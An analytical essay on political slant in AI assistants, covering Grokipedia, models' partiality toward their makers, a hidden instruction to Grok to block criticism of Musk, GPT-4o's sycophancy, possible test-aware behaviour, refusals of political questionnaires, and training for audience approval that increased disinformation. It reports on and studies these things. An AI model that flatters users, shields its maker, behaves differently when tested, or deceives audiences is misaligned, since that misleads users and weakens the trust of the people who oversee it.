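In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model writes, and presented it as less biased than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a language model estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences.

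In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average shift was close to zero. Voting records in Congress explain the difference. If *x* is a politician's position on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the November results fit

shift = 0.067 + 0.227*x*

A conservative at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, a moderate Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves, and a liberal at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates differences between politicians and does not favour a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as supporters would, though their formula implies a small move to the right for someone at the exact centre.

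The study also tested whether Grokipedia favoured politicians whom Musk had helped. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172. Those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money shifted by 0.156. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The language model can't reliably distinguish an author who takes a conservative's side from one who describes conservative positions at length. Koch and Posztos also don't know whether another company's model would have written the biographies the same way, so the stretching may have nothing to do with Musk.

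### Whether Grok won users

Grok's audience grew quickly from a small base, though estimates of its size differ widely. Its share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Grok features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

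Grok is much smaller on the web. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.6% of American visits to seven leading chatbots in October. Its visits rose 11% in a year, compared with 371% for Claude and 109% for Gemini.

These figures don't show why people chose Grok. It is built into X, where about 21% of users try its features and only about 1.9 million people pay for premium services, according to Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*. Many users may have come across Grok on a network they already used. Claude grew faster without advertising a political side, so a conservative reputation was not necessary for growth.

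Musk also doesn't depend on Grok's subscribers. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and he holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Subscriptions to Grok and X brought in about $365 million in 2025, or 2% of the combined company's revenue. SpaceX earns more than three times that annual total every month by renting computing power to Anthropic. Like Vincent Bolloré at CNews, Musk can keep an unprofitable political line for years.

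### Assistants and their makers' scandals

Newspaper owners' business interests influenced their papers' coverage of the 1996 Telecommunications Act, and AI companies have a similar interest in how assistants describe them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Finke and Casper asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story justified a boycott or whether its author was fair. Other models rated how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which left them less room to pick an analysis that gave the result they wanted.

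A simple average would mislead, because some models are kinder to everyone and some scandals are worse than others. The researchers therefore fitted

*Y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ν* + *θχ* + *ε*

where *Y* is the rating, *μ* is the overall average, and *α*, *β*, *γ* and *ν* adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the question. The term *χ* is ½ for a story about the model's own maker and −½ for any other, and *ε* is chance. The remaining number, *θ*, is the company's partiality. It would be 1 if its models were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

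| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

This amounts to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user probably wouldn't notice OpenAI's partiality in any single answer. In one of the most extreme examples, Grok 4.3 discussed a blog post about Grok's tendency to consult Musk's opinions and advised the user that "no changes" were needed.

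The experiment doesn't show why this happens. A company might train for it deliberately, or cause it by accident, for example by training on employees' writing. A model might also develop the tendency without either. Only one instruction of this kind is documented. In February 2025, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that someone had told Grok to block sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

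Finke and Casper note that models may behave differently when they detect a test. This might explain why the newest model from each of the four companies was that company's least partial, although those models may also be fairer. The sample contains few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. Models sometimes doubted that a story was real. A keyword search flagged such doubts in 22% of Claude's answers about Anthropic and 9% of its answers about other companies. Claude sometimes disclosed its conflict of interest, which no other model did.

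By contrast, Promptfoo found that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested. Both findings may be right, because Promptfoo tested an earlier version of Grok with different questions, and its result covers Musk's companies in general.

Competition offers some protection against this kind of bias. Rival companies have no apparent reason to build models that excuse xAI, just as Democratic newspapers had no reason to hide Republican scandals. But this protects only people who consult a rival's assistant. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use more than one company's assistant.

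### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing their anger or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Such behaviour can result from training on people's approval. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

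*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose answer A agrees with the user and answer B is more accurate. If agreement adds 0.5 to A's score and inaccuracy subtracts 0.3, A scores 0.2 higher than B, and raters prefer it only 55% of the time. But training rewards the assistant for giving the higher-scoring answer, so it can learn to agree nearly every time.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave a similar explanation. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. This is the company's own diagnosis, and outsiders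 can't repeat the training to check it.

Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o, the agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The protesters may have been few, and many of them missed the model's warmth, which is different from political agreement.

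### Whether people want assistants that agree with them

Experiments give stronger evidence of demand. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed human choices in a set of training data and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had participants discuss personal conflicts with an assistant. They rated answers that took their side as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use that assistant again.

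Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, tested chatbots on political topics such as gun control with 3,285 participants. People preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them. After short conversations, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbots held more extreme views and were more certain of them.

The experiments offered different alternatives, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Hall's finding that Americans preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party's views. Hall's participants compared single answers and could choose a neutral one, while Rathje and colleagues' experiments mainly contrasted agreement with opposition. People may prefer neutrality to agreement, and agreement to opposition.

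Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who sincerely asks for a neutral assistant might therefore choose one that agrees with them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, readers who want only accuracy reward slant for the same reason. An assistant trained on approval can also learn to give each user a different slant.

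### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its examples of bias come from one political side and, according to Brookings, include "intersectionality" and "systemic racism."

The order leaves companies considerable freedom. It covers only what agencies buy, and developers may include partisan judgements if these are readily accessible to the user. They can comply by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. It asked for documentation and a way to report biased answers, but set no minimum score for models.

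The order was still in force in mid-2026, and outside tests show no general move to the right. Brookings found no significant change in mainstream models other than Grok in 2025, before the budget office issued its guidance. The Washington Post and Convovo tested OpenAI's models in 2026 and found that they still leaned left. The tests used different questions, so they could miss a small shift, and they did not cover the versions agencies buy.

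A company can supply the government with a separate version at little cost, much as xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions. A purchasing rule therefore gives companies little reason to change their public assistants unless they fear other penalties. Some officials have tried to make them fear such penalties. Also in July 2025, according to The New Republic, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

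Pressure may have encouraged caution more than conservatism. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered Brookings' questionnaires, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, often refused. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn. The timing fits a response to Washington, but the companies also had commercial reasons to appear neutral. Meta had announced in April 2025, three months before the order, that Llama 4's political lean was "comparable to Grok."

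### China's content rules

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required assistants and other AI services offered to the public in mainland China to adhere to "core socialist values." Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these principles into tests. A company needs a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A company therefore can't comply by having its model avoid Chinese politics altogether,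 because the model has to give acceptable answers.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. Both deliberate restrictions and heavily censored training text could contribute to these differences, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the 2023 rules.

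The rules push rival companies toward the same position on regulated subjects but leave them free to differ on most others. In Finke and Casper's test, for example, DeepSeek's models defended their maker, while Alibaba's did not.

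## What the news cases predict for AI assistants

News outlets offered different viewpoints when enough people wanted each one, when it was profitable to differ from rivals, and when the market had room for another outlet. AI assistants only partly meet these conditions. People show some preference for assistants that share their politics, but most use them mainly for things other than politics, and one assistant can adapt its answers to each user. The news cases therefore suggest that rival assistants will differ less in slant than rival party newspapers did, and that a user may see little diversity even if the same assistant can argue for every side.

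The evidence about assistants is much thinner than the evidence about newspapers, so these are predictions that future observations could refute.

### Demand for like-minded answers

Party newspapers and partisan cable channels survived because many people preferred news from their own side. If people choose assistants the same way, companies have a reason to build assistants that favor one side.

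In one experiment, most liberals and conservatives did choose a like-minded assistant. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model. One reflected left-leaning principles and drew on outlets such as The Guardian, and the other reflected right-leaning principles and drew on outlets such as Breitbart. When 293 Americans could pick either, 89% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Participants saw a list of each chatbot's news sources before choosing, so they may have been choosing familiar outlets as much as a political slant.

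Party divisions were smaller when people chose among existing AI systems. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans rated answers from four systems and then chose one to help them. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 points in a later one that paid for accurate answers. Politics influenced choices even when money was at stake, but the two parties' choices still overlapped a lot.

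Politics may also matter less when people choose an assistant for everyday use. A British survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that up to 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, used chatbots to find political information in the week before the 2024 election. That is enough people to matter in an election, but most chatbot users had not asked about it even then.

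If people strongly prefer answers that match their politics, supporters of different parties should increasingly choose different assistants as each assistant's politics become better known. If each assistant's users stayed politically mixed for several years, that would be evidence against this prediction.

### What companies gain by differing

Newspapers took opposite political sides partly to avoid competing on price. That motive is strongest when two products are otherwise interchangeable. Assistants differ in how well they write, search and program, so a company can attract customers without taking a political side, as Claude's rapid growth suggests. Economic models of news markets predict that assistants' political answers will differ more if the leading assistants become equally capable and equally cheap.

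Outlets can also differ in what they cover. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) cites a model by Perego and Yuksel in which competing media specialise in issues that divide their audiences, and this specialisation increases disagreement. An assistant answers whatever users ask, so its maker has less reason to specialise.

The incentive to differ also depends on who pays. In 2025, OpenAI earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic earned most of its from businesses. A bank that uses an assistant to answer customers' questions probably wants one that won't offend supporters of either political party, so companies that depend on business customers will probably build blander assistants. Claude tended to take no side on abortion, while GPT-5.5 usually took one. This fits the prediction, but the two companies differ in many other ways that could explain it.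 If a company adopted a strong political line without losing business customers, that would be evidence against the prediction.

Advertising may encourage AI companies to make assistants that agree with each user more than it encourages them to differ from one another. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews a model of social media in which a platform funded by advertising may supply harmful content because it keeps people engaged. A platform that depends on subscription renewals has a weaker incentive to do so. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said it would keep them away from political topics. That rule limits what it can earn directly from a political conversation, but a user who enjoys the conversation may still return and see advertisements in other conversations. Comparing free and paid versions of the same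 assistant would help test this concern. If the version with advertising is no more agreeable, the concern is probably misplaced.

### Cheap entry, shared models

In Steiner's model of radio, a minority may go unserved because the market has room for only a few stations. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, but adapting one costs little. He et al. created their two partisan chatbots with instructions and lists of permitted sources, and web searches cost about $0.48 per participant. Small political groups should therefore be able to get their own assistants more easily than they could have started a newspaper.

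However, assistants that run on the same model may differ less than their makers intend. Both chatbots in He and colleagues' study labelled most headlines correctly, partly because both had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity, scored as liberal even though it cited conservative outlets. If small companies can reliably reverse a borrowed model's positions across many subjects, shared models will limit diversity less than these examples suggest.

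Shared inputs are also hard to distinguish from catering. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' political positions across languages. It considers companies' decisions, training data and the mix of users as possible reasons why companies differ, but cannot identify which is responsible.

### Using more than one assistant

Few households in 1924 read both parties' newspapers, and few heavy viewers of partisan cable channels watch the other side's channels. If people use AI assistants the same way, few will put a political question to two of them, even when both are free. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues describe, 71% of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with about 25% if they had chosen at random among the four systems. Some may have returned out of habit and others because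 they liked the answers. Records showing that many people regularly compare political answers from rival companies' assistants would refute the prediction.

Comparing assistants could be useful, because people listen to assistants whose politics differ from their own. In another experiment by He and colleagues, 412 people used both partisan chatbots. Trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly confirmed it as true, and fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly rejected it as false. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that people gained less trust in true headlines favouring the other side when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them.

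People also believed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points. A second assistant can correct such errors only if it doesn't make them too, and two assistants that run on the same model are more likely to make the same errors.

### Owners' freedom and hidden slant

Washington Post subscribers cancelled in large numbers because the paper withheld a single endorsement, while few viewers seemed to leave the stations that Sinclair moved to the right. Users of assistants may behave more like Sinclair's viewers, because they may not notice a change. An assistant's conversations are private and each one is different, unlike a newspaper's front page, which anyone can read.

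Users may also mistake a slanted answer for a neutral summary. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that models predicted the effects of economic policies more reliably when the correct answer favoured one ideological side. According to the paper, someone who reads that a higher minimum wage sustains employment will probably take this for a summary of research. Finke and Casper likewise note that it takes statistical tests of many answers to detect models' partiality toward their makers.

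Owners should therefore be able to change an assistant's slant without losing many users, unless they advertise the change or a scandal exposes it. Researchers could test this by tracking how much Democrats and Republicans use an assistant before and after its owner quietly changes its instructions to shift its slant. A clear loss of users in the party the new slant disfavours would show that owners have less freedom than predicted here.

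### One assistant with many slants

A newspaper publisher can't move toward one group of readers without moving away from another, but an AI assistant can tailor its answers to each group. This is the largest difference between the two markets, because tailoring could satisfy demand for different viewpoints even if the companies' assistants didn't differ from one another.

Suppose three users want answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from left (0) to right (1). The squared gap between the answer and the user's ideal measures how poorly the answer suits that user. If one company gives everyone the same answer at 0.5, the average squared gap is

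(0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.06

The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that each user picks the company with the closest answer.

| Arrangement | Answers the three users get | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| One company, fixed at 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Two rivals, both fixed at 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Two rivals, fixed at 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2, either one, 0.8 | 0.03 |
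| Two rivals, fixed at 0.35 and 0.8 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.8 | 0.015 |
| Two rivals, fixed at 0 and 1 | 0, either one, 1 | 0.11 |
| One company, tailoring fully | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 |

If each AI assistant gives all its users the same answers, the benefit of competition depends on which viewpoints the rivals choose. Competition helps nobody if they all choose the middle, as in Hotelling's model. If price competition pushes them to positions more extreme than their own users' views, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, they can serve users worse than a single company would.

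A single company can reduce the gap to zero by fully tailoring its answers. A new rival then can't attract anyone by choosing a different slant, because every user already has a perfect match. If the rival also tailors, both companies supply the same three answers, but each user still hears only one of them.

Partial tailoring can also have this effect. An assistant that moves halfway from 0.5 toward each user gives answers of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. The average squared gap is then 0.015, which matches the lowest gap two rivals with fixed answers can achieve.

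A small gap means users get the answers they want, which may not be accurate. If the evidence supports an answer of 0.5, the company with one fixed answer informs all three users correctly, but full tailoring misleads two of them.

Assistants already tailor some answers when users reveal their politics, and new features give them more information about users. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes tools companies are building that remember users' conversations, searches and other data. Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it may be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

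The example leaves out that companies could also serve people who disagree by giving everyone an answer that presents several positions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested whether liberals and conservatives approve of the same answers. On average, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, but the paper concludes that a model could keep broad trust among people who disagree. An assistant that presented several positions would offer diversity within its own answers, so its users would not need a rival assistant to hear the other side.

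### Whether users see through tailored advice

The harm from tailoring depends partly on whether people expect it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models an assistant that advises two people with opposing beliefs and slants its message toward each person's beliefs.

Suppose one person expects a policy to raise employment by 2%, another expects it to lower employment by 2%, and the evidence points to no change. Each person gives equal weight to their own belief and the assistant's report. If the assistant reports zero, their beliefs move to +1% and −1%. If it shades its report by one point toward each person's belief, the first hears +1% and the second hears −1%. People who expect this shading subtract it and still end at +1% and −1%. People who take the report literally end at +1.5% and −1.5%, which is closer together than they started, but not as close as the evidence warrants. If the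 assistant shaded its report by more than two points, people who took it literally would move further apart.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, are less optimistic about people who expect the shading. In their model, an assistant whose objective includes both accuracy and how the user feels shades its messages and also makes them less responsive to the facts. Users who subtract the predictable political tilt therefore still learn less than they would from a neutral assistant.

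*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) directly models competition between AI assistants. Several companies each want to influence what users do. They choose how their assistants will behave, and each user then picks the one that serves them best. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, if companies can tailor their assistants to each user, competition serves every user almost as well as an assistant designed for that user would if it had only the information the companies share. This is because if a user were doing badly, some company could gain by offering that user something better.

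Competition can fail to inform people when companies can't tailor their answers to each person. Suppose company A wants to inform Ann but cares more about keeping Bob uninformed, while company B wants to inform Bob but cares more about keeping Ann uninformed. If each company must give everyone the same answers, informing one person informs both, so both companies may choose to say nothing useful. If they can tailor their answers, A can inform Ann and B can inform Bob.

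This result depends on users knowing which assistant serves them best, which is hard when slant is difficult to detect. The companies' aims, taken together, must also cover each user's interests. When Collina and colleagues used survey data to compare American demographic groups with existing models, this condition held approximately, though some groups were harder to match than others. The result guarantees that people get what they want, including those who mainly want agreement, so each user could still hear only one side even when the result holds.

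### Feedback that could drive rivals apart

Tailoring can make companies' assistants more alike, but training on users' feedback can have the opposite effect. If Democrats choose one assistant and Republicans another, and each company trains its model on what its own users like, the models may diverge, which could then divide their audiences further. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral."

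To test the effect of training, the researchers made two copies of each of three models. They trained one copy on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90% Republican, then gave both 160 survey questions that were not in the training. The two copies chose different answers to 12%, 21% and 41% of the questions, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but in all 15 runs the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. With gentler training, the copies of two of the models differed on only 3–4% of questions.

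The researchers also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four assistants. After each round, an assistant at position *z* moves to

*z*′ = *z* + 0.05(*f* − *z*) − 0.01*z*

where *f* is the average position of its users' feedback on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The last term pulls the assistant back toward neutral. If *f* stays at 0.32, the expected average for an audience that is 90% Republican, an assistant that starts at zero moves to 0.016 after one round and eventually settles near 0.27. Small initial differences between assistants can therefore grow without any company choosing a political side.

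Whether these differences grow depends on how much users care about politics and how strongly companies train on feedback. The experimental estimates are compatible with either outcome. The researchers simulated the feedback, chose a deliberately extreme 90% split, and did not test whether people would notice the resulting differences and switch assistants.

Combining feedback from both parties largely prevented the divergence. In a test with a smaller model, the copies differed on 32% of questions when they learned from separate feedback, but on only 4% when both learned from the general population. A company can balance its own users' feedback this way, but it has little reason to share data with rivals. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits, and note that someone would still have to decide whose preferences count in a common target.

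Tailoring might also weaken the spiral. When the researchers labelled feedback with the user's party, the model Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. In the main experiment, Mistral's two copies had differed least from each other and Qwen's had differed most. This fits the prediction that tailoring replaces differences between companies, but it comes from a single training run per model. The prediction would be wrong if the assistants that tailor most also move furthest apart in the answers they give when they have no information about the user.

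### The case for competition as a remedy

Some legal scholars want regulators to rely more on competition to reduce bias. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) argues that European law addresses subtle political bias mostly by accident. The AI Act focuses on how companies develop their systems, and the Digital Services Act on harmful or illegal content on online platforms. Stricter rules about political answers would require someone to decide which answers are acceptable, and governments could abuse that power. Lower barriers to entry would instead reduce the influence of any one company's model and allow a wider range of answers.

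The news cases support part of the argument that competition produces viewpoint diversity. More independent owners make it harder for a government or company to suppress a story. But new AI companies don't necessarily bring new viewpoints. They may copy the majority's choice, build on the same models or tailor their answers to the same users.

Kuenzler and Schmid also recognise that companies competing for attention may not serve the public. They want users to have a say in how companies choose data, train models and evaluate answers. That could help people who want balanced information, but also people who want assistants to agree with them. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that politically diverse assistants could worsen polarisation because people may seek out the ones that reinforce their beliefs. It recommends neutral assistants and independent monitoring of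 their political bias.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition for approval could also make assistants less truthful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

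The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Its other two pairings are partly misleading. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the vote gain came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% of votes with the same training method.

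The percentages are also relative increases, and the behaviour was often rare before training. The table shows the share of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected each problem before and after training with the second method. The last column averages the results across both models and both training methods for a different simulated audience, which the researchers described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography.

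| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Average relative change with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |

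Populism and misrepresentation increased with both audiences. The evidence on disinformation is weaker, because Llama's social media posts became more accurate and, with one of the two audiences, campaign disinformation did not rise on average.

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches written by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so training on a simulated audience did make the pitches more persuasive to real people. El and Zou did not run this test for political messages, and the result doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because they were deceptive. Real users may also know enough to reject a false claim, or may learn later that it was false, as readers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model.

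The experiment tests the effect of training for approval more directly than the effect of competition between companies. The competing messages came from the same model, and the number of companies never changed. A company with no rivals could train its assistant the same way to keep people using it.
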